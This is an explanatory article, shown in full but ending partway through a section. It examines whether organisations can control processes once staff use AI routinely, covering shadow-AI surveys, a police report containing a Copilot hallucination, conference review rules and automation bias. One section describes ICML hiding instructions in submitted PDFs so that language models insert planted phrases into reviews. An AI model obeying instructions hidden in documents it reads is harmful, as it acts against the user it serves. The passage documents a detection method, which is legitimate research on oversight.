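# Human control of AI-supported work once AI use is routine

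## What does it mean to control a process in which people use AI?

In an AI-supported process, people use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the steps leading to an official or practical result, such as a court ruling, a diagnosis, a grade or a benefit decision. The AI is often a language model, a program that produces text in answer to a request. People use it to summarise a file, look up a rule or draft a letter, and then put their own name to the result.

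AI use becomes routine once people no longer announce it or decide on it each time. People disagree about whether anyone still controls the result at that point. Some argue that control is lost because nobody can police each person's AI use. Others argue that an organisation can stay in control by designing the process, checking its results and keeping the power to stop it. Much of the disagreement is about what "control" covers.

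Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise. On this definition, an organisation can have control, as a person can, and can steer its members through constraints and incentives without directing each of their actions. Chin and colleagues add that losing control at one level need not mean losing it at a higher level. Anyone who reports a loss of control therefore has to specify who lost it and over what.

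### A benefits office with an AI assistant

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. A caseworker opens a claim, asks an AI assistant to draft the decision, compares the draft with the file, corrects it and signs. The office wants to pay the people who qualify, refuse those who do not, and give reasons that would stand up on appeal.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a real office similar to this one. In 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google-run tool on appeals against unemployment benefit decisions. A state employee acting as referee still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the documents and the relevant law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must sign off on the ruling, which can take another 10 to 30 minutes. The contract required that 90 percent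 of the rulings be correct, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The agency says it has fixed these faults. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," said state senator Skip Daly, who worried less about the tool than about the people working with it.

At Nevada's contractual minimum, the imaginary office would receive 1,000 faulty drafts a year. What matters is what happens to them next.

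### Use, checking and results

The manager of that office might want to control three things. The first is the use of AI, which includes which caseworkers use it, which tool they choose, and for which steps. The second is the checking, or whether a caseworker really compares the draft with the file before signing. The third is the result, meaning which claims the office pays and refuses, and how often it gets them wrong.

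The manager could lose the first of these completely. Some caseworkers might use the approved assistant while others use a chatbot on their own phones. (AI use that the employer has not approved or does not know about is called shadow AI.) The finished letters would look alike. The checking is hardly easier to see, because a signature looks the same whether the caseworker spent twenty minutes on the file or none. But the office can still draw a random sample of decided claims every week and have an investigator who had no part in the decision work out each claim afresh from the evidence.

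American unemployment offices already audit samples of their decisions under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the yearly quota at 480 paid claims per state, or 360 in the ten smallest states, plus 450 denied ones. The department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that independent state investigators reconstruct each claim from verified data and establish what caused any error and who was responsible. The report form lists the claimant, the employer, the agency and "other" as possible responsible parties. It has no category for software, so if a caseworker's chatbot misread a payslip, the mistake would presumably count as the agency's. The programme dates from before 1996, and its investigators can tell whether a decision was right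 without knowing how the caseworker wrote it.

A sample of 480 claims is large enough to reveal a change in quality. If 5 percent of the imaginary office's decisions are wrong, perfectly accurate investigators will find about 24 errors in the sample. If the rate doubles to 10 percent, they will find about 48, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce, and they can estimate the true rate to within about 2.7 percentage points. But sampling alone does not correct errors in the remaining claims, which would contain about 950 of every 1,000 wrong decisions in a year.

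The office keeps control of the result only if it acts on what the investigators find. Suppose they trace a run of wrongful refusals to drafts that apply an outdated earnings limit. The office can suspend refusals on that ground, reopen the ones it has already sent, and have ordinary software do the calculation. These steps change what the process does, even though the office still doesn't know who used which tool. The office will learn from next month's sample whether the change worked.

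Conversely, an office can control how its staff use AI without controlling the process in which they use it. It might log every request staff make to the approved assistant and punish anyone who opens another, yet still pay the wrong people all year because the assistant misreads the law and nobody re-examines finished claims.

Organisation theory had a version of this distinction long before language models. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that an organisation can measure essentially two things: what its people do, and what comes of it. Which of them will serve depends on the work:

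- In a tin-can plant, managers understand production so well that watching the work is enough. If every step is right, the cans are right.
- In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down the rules of good buying, but the owner can measure each buyer's markdowns, stock turnover and profit margin.
- The Apollo moon programme allowed both kinds of measurement. Because a single failure would have cost so much, hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.
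- A corporate research laboratory allows neither. Nobody can prescribe the steps to a discovery, and its value may take decades to appear, so the laboratory has to select its people carefully and rely on their training and professional values.

Like the boutique, a benefits office that cannot see how its staff use AI can still check their results, because for most claims the law and the evidence fix a right answer that an investigator can find again. A judge deciding a novel case or an examiner marking an original essay is closer to the laboratory, since there may be no such answer to check against. A hospital may resemble Apollo in how much harm one mistake can do.

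### In, on and over the loop

Writers on AI usually describe a person's position in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines the best-known arrangement, the human in the loop, as embedding human oversight directly into AI decision-making. Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a company glossary entry, distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who supervises and steps in only for exceptions and errors, and a human over the loop, who sets the framework within which the system operates. Usage is unsettled, especially for the last term. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) write of a human above the loop, by which they mean such things as rules for passing difficult cases up to a higher tier.

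In the benefits office, the caseworker is in the loop because they sign each draft. A team leader is on the loop because they watch the day's decisions on a screen and can hold one back. The director is over the loop because they decide that the assistant may draft approvals but never refusals.

A person can be in the loop without influencing what comes out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. If that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". A caseworker who signs drafts without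 reading them, for example, is in the loop only formally. However, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* attributes many failures of such arrangements to technical design decisions outside the person's control, and warns against making that person the scapegoat.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which regulations tend to conflate. They define control as operational measures people take to prevent failures, either before or while a system runs. Oversight is review after the event, or policy and governance work, that detects failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. It can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control.

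Britain's school examinations in 2020 show that a process can have oversight without control. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

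The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on what is included in the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector can be seen as overseeing the line, or as the human in the loop of a single system that includes both. The benefits office faces the same choice about its investigators. They are part of how the office controls its decisions if they examine claims before the letters go out and can hold the letters back, but they provide oversight if they examine claims already paid. Manheim and Homewood leave the classification to management but want the method, its purpose and how it might fail to be documented.

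They also suggest a rough measure for any such arrangement, found by multiplying the share of cases it covers, the share of errors it detects in those cases, and the share of detected errors that somebody then corrects. The weekly sample scores badly because it covers less than 5 percent of claims. Caseworkers who read every draft cover all the claims, and even if they caught only a third of the errors, they would directly correct far more than the investigators do. However, the sample can reveal a common cause of errors, which the office can then remove for all 10,000 claims.

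Institutional control is control that an organisation or regulator exercises over the whole process. It includes both what Manheim and Homewood call control (choosing which tools are permitted and having the power to halt a class of decisions) and what they call oversight (auditing finished work). Individual-level control governs what each user does, through bans, duties to disclose AI use, instructions to check its output, and sanctions.

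### The argument that control is lost

The pessimistic position starts from the individual user. Robbins (2024), in *Beyond convenience*, observes that the work under way on AI law and design does little to constrain how individuals use the technology. Robbins is writing about everyday life, where the answer is for people to settle for themselves which tasks they want to keep, and does not conclude that organisations have lost control of anything. Carried over to the workplace, though, the observation can serve as the start of a longer argument:

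1. An organisation cannot see its members' use of AI.
2. It therefore cannot enforce rules about that use on individuals.
3. Individuals do not reliably check what the AI produces.
4. Routine use erodes their ability to check it.
5. Control of the process consists in control of its users.

It follows, on this view, that the organisation has lost control of the process.

In the benefits office, premises 1 and 2 mean that the manager cannot govern the caseworkers' use of AI from outside, and premise 3 means that the caseworkers' own care does not make up for this. Premise 4 adds that their ability to catch errors can decline over time. A caseworker who has not worked out a claim unaided for three years may no longer notice a bad draft even when trying to, a loss of skill that researchers call deskilling. Premise 5 connects the caseworkers' use of AI to what the office finally pays or refuses.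 Without it, the argument establishes only that the office does not control that use.

There are reasons to accept premise 5. An office acts only through its people, including investigators and directors, who may well be using the same chatbot. A claimant who loses an income may also care about more than the error rate, and want the refusal to come from a person who understood the case and could have decided otherwise. This is close to what philosophers mean by meaningful human control, and weekly sampling does not provide it.

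The institutional reply denies premise 5 and can accept the others. Its supporters hold that an organisation controls a process by deciding which steps exist, which tools may perform them, who re-examines the results and when the work must stop. The policy scholar Ben Green has proposed a shift of this kind, from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. The theory behind the reply comes from Chin and colleagues, on whose account the office can lose control at the level of the caseworker's screen and keep it at the level of the decisions it issues. Official guidance is broadly similar. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) says that the effectiveness of oversight depends on how organisations design and implement it, and calls for supporting organisational practices, training and technical safeguards. The reply works only if someone can recognise a wrong decision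 and someone has the authority to act on it.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on whether an organisation can find out who uses AI and enforce rules on them. Premise 3 is a claim about how often people who check AI output catch its errors, and premise 4 is a claim about whether people keep the ability to check once they use AI routinely. Premises 3 and 5 both raise the questions of what would make one person's oversight meaningful and what the law requires of the person and of the organisation. Premise 5 also depends on what an institution can control that a single user cannot, whether institutions have kept control where they tried, and what could defeat them.

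## Can an organisation find out who uses AI and enforce rules on them?

The argument that control is lost starts from the claim that managers do not know who uses AI and so can hardly enforce rules about it. Surveys, a well-documented police case and two scientific conferences that tried to punish AI use give some idea of how far this is true.

### How much AI use people hide

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It comes from the University of Melbourne and was partly funded by the consultancy KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 44 percent admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it. Excluding people who had done so only rarely, the figures are 31 and 42 percent. Some of this is confusion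 more than disobedience, since 56 percent had used AI at work without knowing whether the rules allowed it. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), so the answers are almost two years old.

Gillespie and colleagues found that employees in government, health care and transport were the least likely to use AI, with 43 to 47 percent using it. But after adjusting for how often people used AI, they found no difference between industries in how much of the use was careless or inappropriate.

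EDUCAUSE, an American professional association, surveyed university staff in autumn 2025 for *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, which Zoom sponsored. Of the 1,960 respondents, 94 percent had used AI for work in the previous six months, and 56 percent had used tools that their institution did not provide. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true figures may be lower. Only 54 percent knew of any policy on using AI at work. Even among cybersecurity and privacy staff, 30 percent knew of none, which EDUCAUSE takes as a sign that many institutions have not written one.

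Most of the other figures in circulation come from companies with something to sell:

- PagerDuty, a software company, found that 66 percent of office professionals had used AI tools they thought their employer did not permit, as reported in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*.
- Lenovo, the computer maker, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries. Up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.
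- Cybernews, a security news site, surveyed 1,003 employed Americans in August 2025. MarketingProfs reports that 59 percent used tools their employer had not approved, but also that 57 percent said their direct manager knew about this and supported it.

These numbers differ partly because they come from different questions. A tool that the employer did not provide may still be permitted, and the Cybernews figures suggest that colleagues know about a lot of shadow AI use. Head office may be unaware of use that the team leader knows about.

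All of these surveys also depend on people admitting to something they may be hiding. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) point out in *Underreporting of AI use* that estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use. The students' figures for their peers were about 30 percentage points higher than for themselves. As KQED notes, this could mean that students under-report their own use, overestimate everyone else's, or both.

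A list experiment avoids some of this problem. Researchers show people a list of activities and ask only how many they have done, not which, so nobody has to confess. A random half of the group sees one extra item, such as cheating with AI, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who have done it. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter post, quotes a study of undergraduates in which this method found almost three times as many AI cheats as direct questions did. Employees might be more or less candid than students, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that their own figures may be too low, even though their survey was anonymous.

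### Why people hide it, and what bans do

Some people hide their AI use because they fear punishment. In interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, five of the eight whose companies did not allow AI said they used it secretly.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), the study behind these interviews, also reports their reason: without AI they would work more slowly than their colleagues, and they were unwilling to give it up.

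But people also hide AI use where it isn't explicitly banned. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers, excluding anyone whose organisation explicitly prohibited generative AI. The participants still removed signs of AI from their work, and saw their ability to do so as proof of expertise. If this is common, an employer who lifts a ban will not necessarily learn who uses AI.

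Many employers have also said little about what they expect. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which 78 percent of executives wanted to discipline workers for shadow AI use. Only 21 percent of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, and 34 percent did not know which tools their employer had approved.

Clearer rules might help, but Gillespie and colleagues conclude from the Melbourne survey that outright bans may be ineffective. Among employees whose employer had banned generative AI, 67 percent reported behaviour such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools. The figure was 56 percent where a policy guided the use of AI and 33 percent where there was no policy.

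The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. The percentages appear to cover only employees who use AI, and under a ban those are largely people who have decided to ignore it. A ban could halve the number of users even if 67 percent of those who remained uploaded files. Employers with the most sensitive information may also be the most likely to impose a ban. Still, many employees evidently keep using AI under a ban, and they put company information at risk when they do.

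Employers can use software to detect some AI use, but software on a company laptop cannot detect what an employee types into a phone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that staff run on company machines without approval. The paper also cites a 2025 IBM study in which only 37 percent of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use.

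### A football match that never took place

In November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had recommended keeping Maccabi's supporters out, and on 16 October the safety advisory group, which advises the city council on events at the stadium, agreed. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report before the group reconsidered the matter on 24 October. According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

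Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, set out what happened in a letter to the Home Secretary. Cooke was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to a committee of MPs on 6 January 2026. But another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". (A hallucination is false content that an AI model presents as fact.)

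Guildford told the MPs "We do not use AI" and said an officer had "basically Googled" earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Paul Kohler, a member of the committee, said he had asked about AI twice and received a denial both times, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). Guildford then wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. Radio Royal reports that he apologised and said he had believed what he told them.

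If that is so, the head of a large police force did not know how his own staff had produced one of its most closely examined documents, even after weeks of questions about it, which illustrates premise 1 well. The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the police report. Another was the claim that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, when Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal. Cooke blamed confirmation bias for the way the force presented its evidence. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the MPs later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. A reader of the police report could not have told which of its errors came from AI.

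Even without knowing that, anyone could have discovered from a list of West Ham's fixtures that the match was fictitious. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but Cooke found that some of the report had bypassed it and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". The police briefing on 16 October did not mention the invented match, so the advisory group had not heard of it when it first decided to exclude the supporters. The group had been told of the match by the time it reviewed that decision, and the review was supposed to rest on robust information.

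Individual sanctions may still follow. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stresses that the notices issued to those under investigation do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow. Two of the allegations against more senior people concern the accuracy of the document and their oversight of it. The watchdog can examine these allegations even if those people did not know about Copilot.

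### What a text detector can prove

If an organisation cannot rely on what its staff say about their AI use, it might examine their writing instead. AI-text detectors look for statistical differences between human and machine prose. Some are programs trained on many examples of both to recognise features that tend to distinguish them. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it, because language models tend to produce more predictable text than people do.

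A detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more AI-written texts but also flags more human ones. No single figure describes a detector's accuracy, because its error rates change with the model that produced the text, the length of the passage, the writer's style and the amount of editing. An organisation would have to measure those rates on the kind of writing its own staff do.

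Even a detector that seems accurate can lead an organisation to accuse a lot of innocent people. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. An office runs 1,000 texts through it, 100 of which are AI-written. The detector flags 80 of those, plus 9 of the 900 human texts. If the office accuses all 89 people whose texts were flagged, about 10 percent of them will be innocent.

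Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 texts, or 2 percent, are AI-written. The detector catches 16 of them, but it also flags about 10 of the 980 human texts. Around 38 percent of the accused are now innocent, although the detector is exactly as good as before. In general, if *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

innocent share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

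The rarer the offence, the larger the share of flags that fall on innocent people. To bring that share down to 1 percent in the second case, the office would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one human text in 6,000. As more people comply with a ban, a flag therefore becomes weaker evidence against any one of them.

The same detector can be much more useful for estimating overall AI use. If it flags a share *q* of all texts, the office can estimate the true share as (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). With 89 texts flagged out of 1,000, that gives (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10 percent, which is the true share in this example. The office would need good estimates of the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. It could estimate *f* roughly by running the detector on letters its staff wrote before language models were available. It would then know roughly how common AI use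 was without being able to identify the users. Premise 1 is therefore stronger as a claim about individuals than about the workforce as a whole.

### When the rules allow some AI use

The calculation so far assumes that any use of AI breaks the rules, but most workplaces allow some uses. A benefits office might let caseworkers use AI to tidy up their sentences but not to decide claims. A detector may pick up traces of AI in both cases, but it cannot show whether the caseworker or the AI decided the claim.

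The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI research conferences, relies on researchers to review each other's papers. It ran into this problem when it wrote rules for its 2026 meeting. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers, with 150 and 74 replies. About 70 percent of respondents said they were likely to use a language model to polish their reviews, and about 40 percent said a ban on AI help with writing would hamper them. The organisers recognised that if they allowed polishing, they could no longer use certain detection tools to catch people who broke the remaining rules.

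Suppose that out of 1,000 reviewers, 700 use AI only for polishing, which the rules allow, 20 let it write the whole review, which the rules forbid, and 280 use no AI. If the detector flags half of the polished reviews and otherwise performs as before, it will flag about 369 reviews. Only 16 of those reviewers, about 4 percent, will have broken a rule.

ICML settled on two policies. Policy A prohibited any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review, but not to assess the paper or write the review. Policy B also required any tools they used to keep submissions confidential, which Agarwal and colleagues admit they could not realistically enforce. They relied on reviewers' honesty, as conferences have always done with confidentiality.

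### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

Policy A banned AI use, which gave the organisers a much simpler rule to enforce, and they found a better way to enforce it than a text detector. Policy A is the closest thing to a natural experiment on premise 2. Its reviewers had either chosen it or said they were happy with either policy, and all of them had explicitly agreed to use no AI.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where a language model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review. For each paper, the organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer writing unaided would be extremely unlikely to use both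 by accident. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. A person checked each review to make sure that the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers then deleted the offending reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The organisers removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

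The heaviest penalty was rejection of the reviewers' own papers. ICML requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer, for each paper they submit. If that person broke the rule, the conference rejected the paper. It rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 reviewers who broke the rule were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

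Agarwal and colleagues put the probability that ICML wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001, which makes its evidence far stronger than an ordinary detector's. The 795 flagged reviews made up about 1 percent of the total, which implies roughly 80,000 reviews. If half of those fell under Policy A, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have wrongly accused the writers of about 400 reviews. ICML avoided this base-rate problem because its false-alarm rate was practically zero.

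The 1 percent is a lower bound on how often reviewers broke the rule. The organisers counted violations only under Policy A but divided them by the reviews under both policies. If half the reviews fell under Policy A, the rate among them was about 2 percent. Language models also did not always follow the hidden instruction, but correcting for that would not change much. If they followed it only 80 percent of the time, the count would rise from 795 to about 1,000. The larger unknown is how many reviewers used AI in ways the method was unlikely to catch. The organisers say it may have found only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gave the whole paper to a model and pasted its answer into the form. A reviewer who asked a chatbot for the paper's main weaknesses and then wrote the review themselves would also have broken Policy A, probably without leaving a trace.

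So premise 2 is too strong, because an organisation can enforce a rule on individuals, with severe penalties and almost no risk of punishing the innocent. But unlike most employers, ICML had a group of people who had agreed to a total ban, and it supplied the document they would be tempted to give to a chatbot. A benefits office receives its payslips and tenancy agreements from claimants. If the office planted hidden instructions in them, it might also disrupt the AI assistant it wants its caseworkers to use.

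ICML's enforcement also gave it some control over the use of AI, but not over the quality of the reviews. The organisers said explicitly that they were not judging the quality of the reviews they flagged. Some of those may have been perceptive, and some reviews by people who obeyed the rule were presumably poor.

### Disclosure instead of a ban

By contrast, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, let authors and reviewers use language models for its 2026 meeting if they disclosed it. Under the policy, which ICLR restated in November 2025, they remained responsible for whatever the models produced and could not make false claims or misrepresent results. The conference would reject papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have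 their own papers rejected.

ICLR used detection tools only to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely. Because the tools can be wrong, the organisers promised to act only if one of the senior researchers overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence of a problem. An invented reference is good evidence because anyone can check that it does not exist. Courts rely on the same kind of evidence when they sanction lawyers for citing invented cases.

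This is fairer than punishing people based on a score, but it makes the duty to disclose hard to enforce by itself. An author who uses AI extensively, checks everything and tells nobody may leave no concrete evidence. The people most likely to face a penalty are those whose work contains false statements, and they would have broken the rules even if they had disclosed their use of AI. In practice, enforcement therefore depends mostly on the rule against false statements, which is a check on the finished work.

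Disclosure can also harm honest people. Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost credibility and trust. If managers think less of a report once they know that AI helped to write it, employees who obey a disclosure rule damage their own reputation, while colleagues who keep quiet avoid that harm. An organisation could change that by treating disclosure as routine and not penalising it. It would get more honest answers, though it still could not verify them.

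### Does a rule need to be fully enforceable?

Kotsko's essay *Every law is unenforceable* defends a near-total AI ban at UC Berkeley's law school against the common objection that such bans are unenforceable. He replies that the same is true of every law. People drive drunk and commit murder in every country, and nobody proposes to legalise either just because the police cannot prevent every case. Kotsko bans all use of AI in his own teaching and concedes that he has surely missed papers that used it. But he argues that a rule expresses what an institution values, and that even an imperfect rule forces people to hide their use, prevents them from treating it as normal and may make them ashamed of it. A reader's comment below the essay adds that simple barriers work on most people, because most people do what is convenient.

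Kotsko is right that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it, and the ICML case shows that a conference can catch and punish at least some offenders. But there is little evidence on how much a rule changes behaviour. ICML did not compare its reviewers with a similar group who faced no ban, so nobody can tell how many it deterred. Hundreds of reviewers were careless enough to trigger the hidden instructions even though news of them was public for almost the whole review period, but perhaps thousands of others would have used AI without the ban.

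The comparison with drunk driving is also imperfect because most office work has no equivalent of a breath test, which detects what the law prohibits. An employer cannot supervise a caseworker's whole job the way a university can supervise an examination. And where the rules allow some AI use, the employer would need to know what the caseworker asked the AI to do and how much of the answer they accepted.

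Whether a rule is useful when some people break it depends on its purpose. Kotsko wants students to learn how to absorb and digest information for themselves, and a student who hands that work to AI doesn't learn this, even if the essay is excellent. A ban on AI use therefore benefits each student who obeys it, even if others don't. Similarly, a rule against pasting claimants' medical records into public chatbots is worth having even if it stops only half of the uploads, because the records in that half stay private.

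Driving AI use into hiding does more harm in a public office than in a classroom, where Kotsko counts the secrecy as a benefit because it makes cheating shameful. An office that wants to correct its mistakes needs people to say how they made them, and a threat of punishment makes them less likely to do so. Xia and colleagues found that hiding AI use reduced opportunities to learn from colleagues and undermined transparency. In the West Midlands case, it took an inspection with 20 interviews to uncover what one frank conversation inside the force might have revealed before the report went out.

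Rules for individual staff can keep confidential files out of public tools, set expectations for people who want to comply, and give the organisation grounds to act when it catches someone breaking them. They are much less effective at ensuring that the work is right. The rule that matters most to a claimant is that the caseworker must check the draft before signing it, and a caseworker can break that rule while using an approved tool.

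## Do people who check AI output catch its errors?

Premise 3 of the argument that control is lost is that individuals do not reliably check what the AI produces. A caseworker who reads every draft can still miss a mistake or "correct" a draft that was right. Needless corrections get less attention than missed mistakes, but they can do just as much damage when the AI is usually right.

### How review can leave as many errors as before

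Suppose the benefits office's assistant has improved and now gets only 2 percent of its drafts wrong, or 200 of 10,000 a year. Caseworkers catch and correct half of these, leaving 100. But they also wrongly overturn 1 percent of the 9,800 correct drafts, which adds 98 errors. The office has paid people to read 10,000 drafts and reduced its wrong decisions for the year only from 200 to 198.

In general, if *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct drafts that they wrongly overturn, then:

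share of decisions wrong after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*)

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than *w*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that caseworkers catch, and *w* is the share of correct drafts that they wrongly overturn. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch half of the errors, they must wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.02 percent of the correct drafts. Above that rate, the office would make fewer errors by sending the drafts out unread.

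| Drafts wrong | Errors caught | Correct drafts overturned | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 200 | 198 |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 200 | 138 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 200 | 110 |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 590 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 50 | about 125 |

Correct drafts outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so lowering the rate of wrongful overturning by one percentage point prevents 98 errors, while raising the catch rate by one point prevents two. The office might therefore ask a second person to review the 198 drafts that caseworkers want to overturn. If that person restores 80 percent of the correct drafts among them and mistakenly reinstates 10 percent of the faulty ones, about 130 errors remain.

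The same caseworkers would remove 410 errors if the assistant had the 10 percent error rate that Nevada's contract allowed, but at 0.5 percent they would more than double the number of errors. Review that helped when the office bought its assistant can therefore become harmful as the assistant improves, even if the caseworkers are just as careful as before.

These sums count all errors as equal. An office may reasonably accept several wrongful payments to prevent one wrongful refusal, and should then weight the two errors differently. But the arithmetic explains why researchers use more than one standard for a good reviewer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish error detection, which means spotting inadequate output and deciding whether to override it, from synergy, which also requires the reviewer to trust the AI when it is working well. At its best,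 synergy means the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

People miss AI errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among doctors using decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can lead to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors and omission errors. A pilot makes a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire, although the other instruments look normal. Overlooking a loss of height because no alarm has sounded is an omission error.

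Complacency means failing to look at the evidence. A caseworker whose last 200 AI drafts were fine may stop opening the payslips, and so miss evidence that the next draft is wrong. In 2010 the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military to argue that both complacency and automation bias come from how people allocate their attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. On this account, a busy person can miss an error without being lazy or gullible, simply by attending to something else that seems to need it more.

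Anchoring affects people who do check the AI's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as people being more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. An anchored caseworker opens the payslip and works out the claim, but starts from the figure in the AI's draft and settles too close to it.

Aviation research also suggested that better machines would not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recall the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge identified in 1983: as a system takes over more of the work, its operators become less aware of the situation and less prepared to step in when it matters. (They may also lose the skill to do so.)

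Language models could make all of this worse, because their mistakes come in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this concern as plausible, though the studies it covers did not test it directly. Several experiments do measure what happens when a language model gives people wrong advice.

### Doctors with faulty advice

In summer 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

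*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received only error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice was faulty in only half of the second group's cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. It does show that a course in critical evaluation and the freedom to ignore the AI did not protect them from faulty advice.

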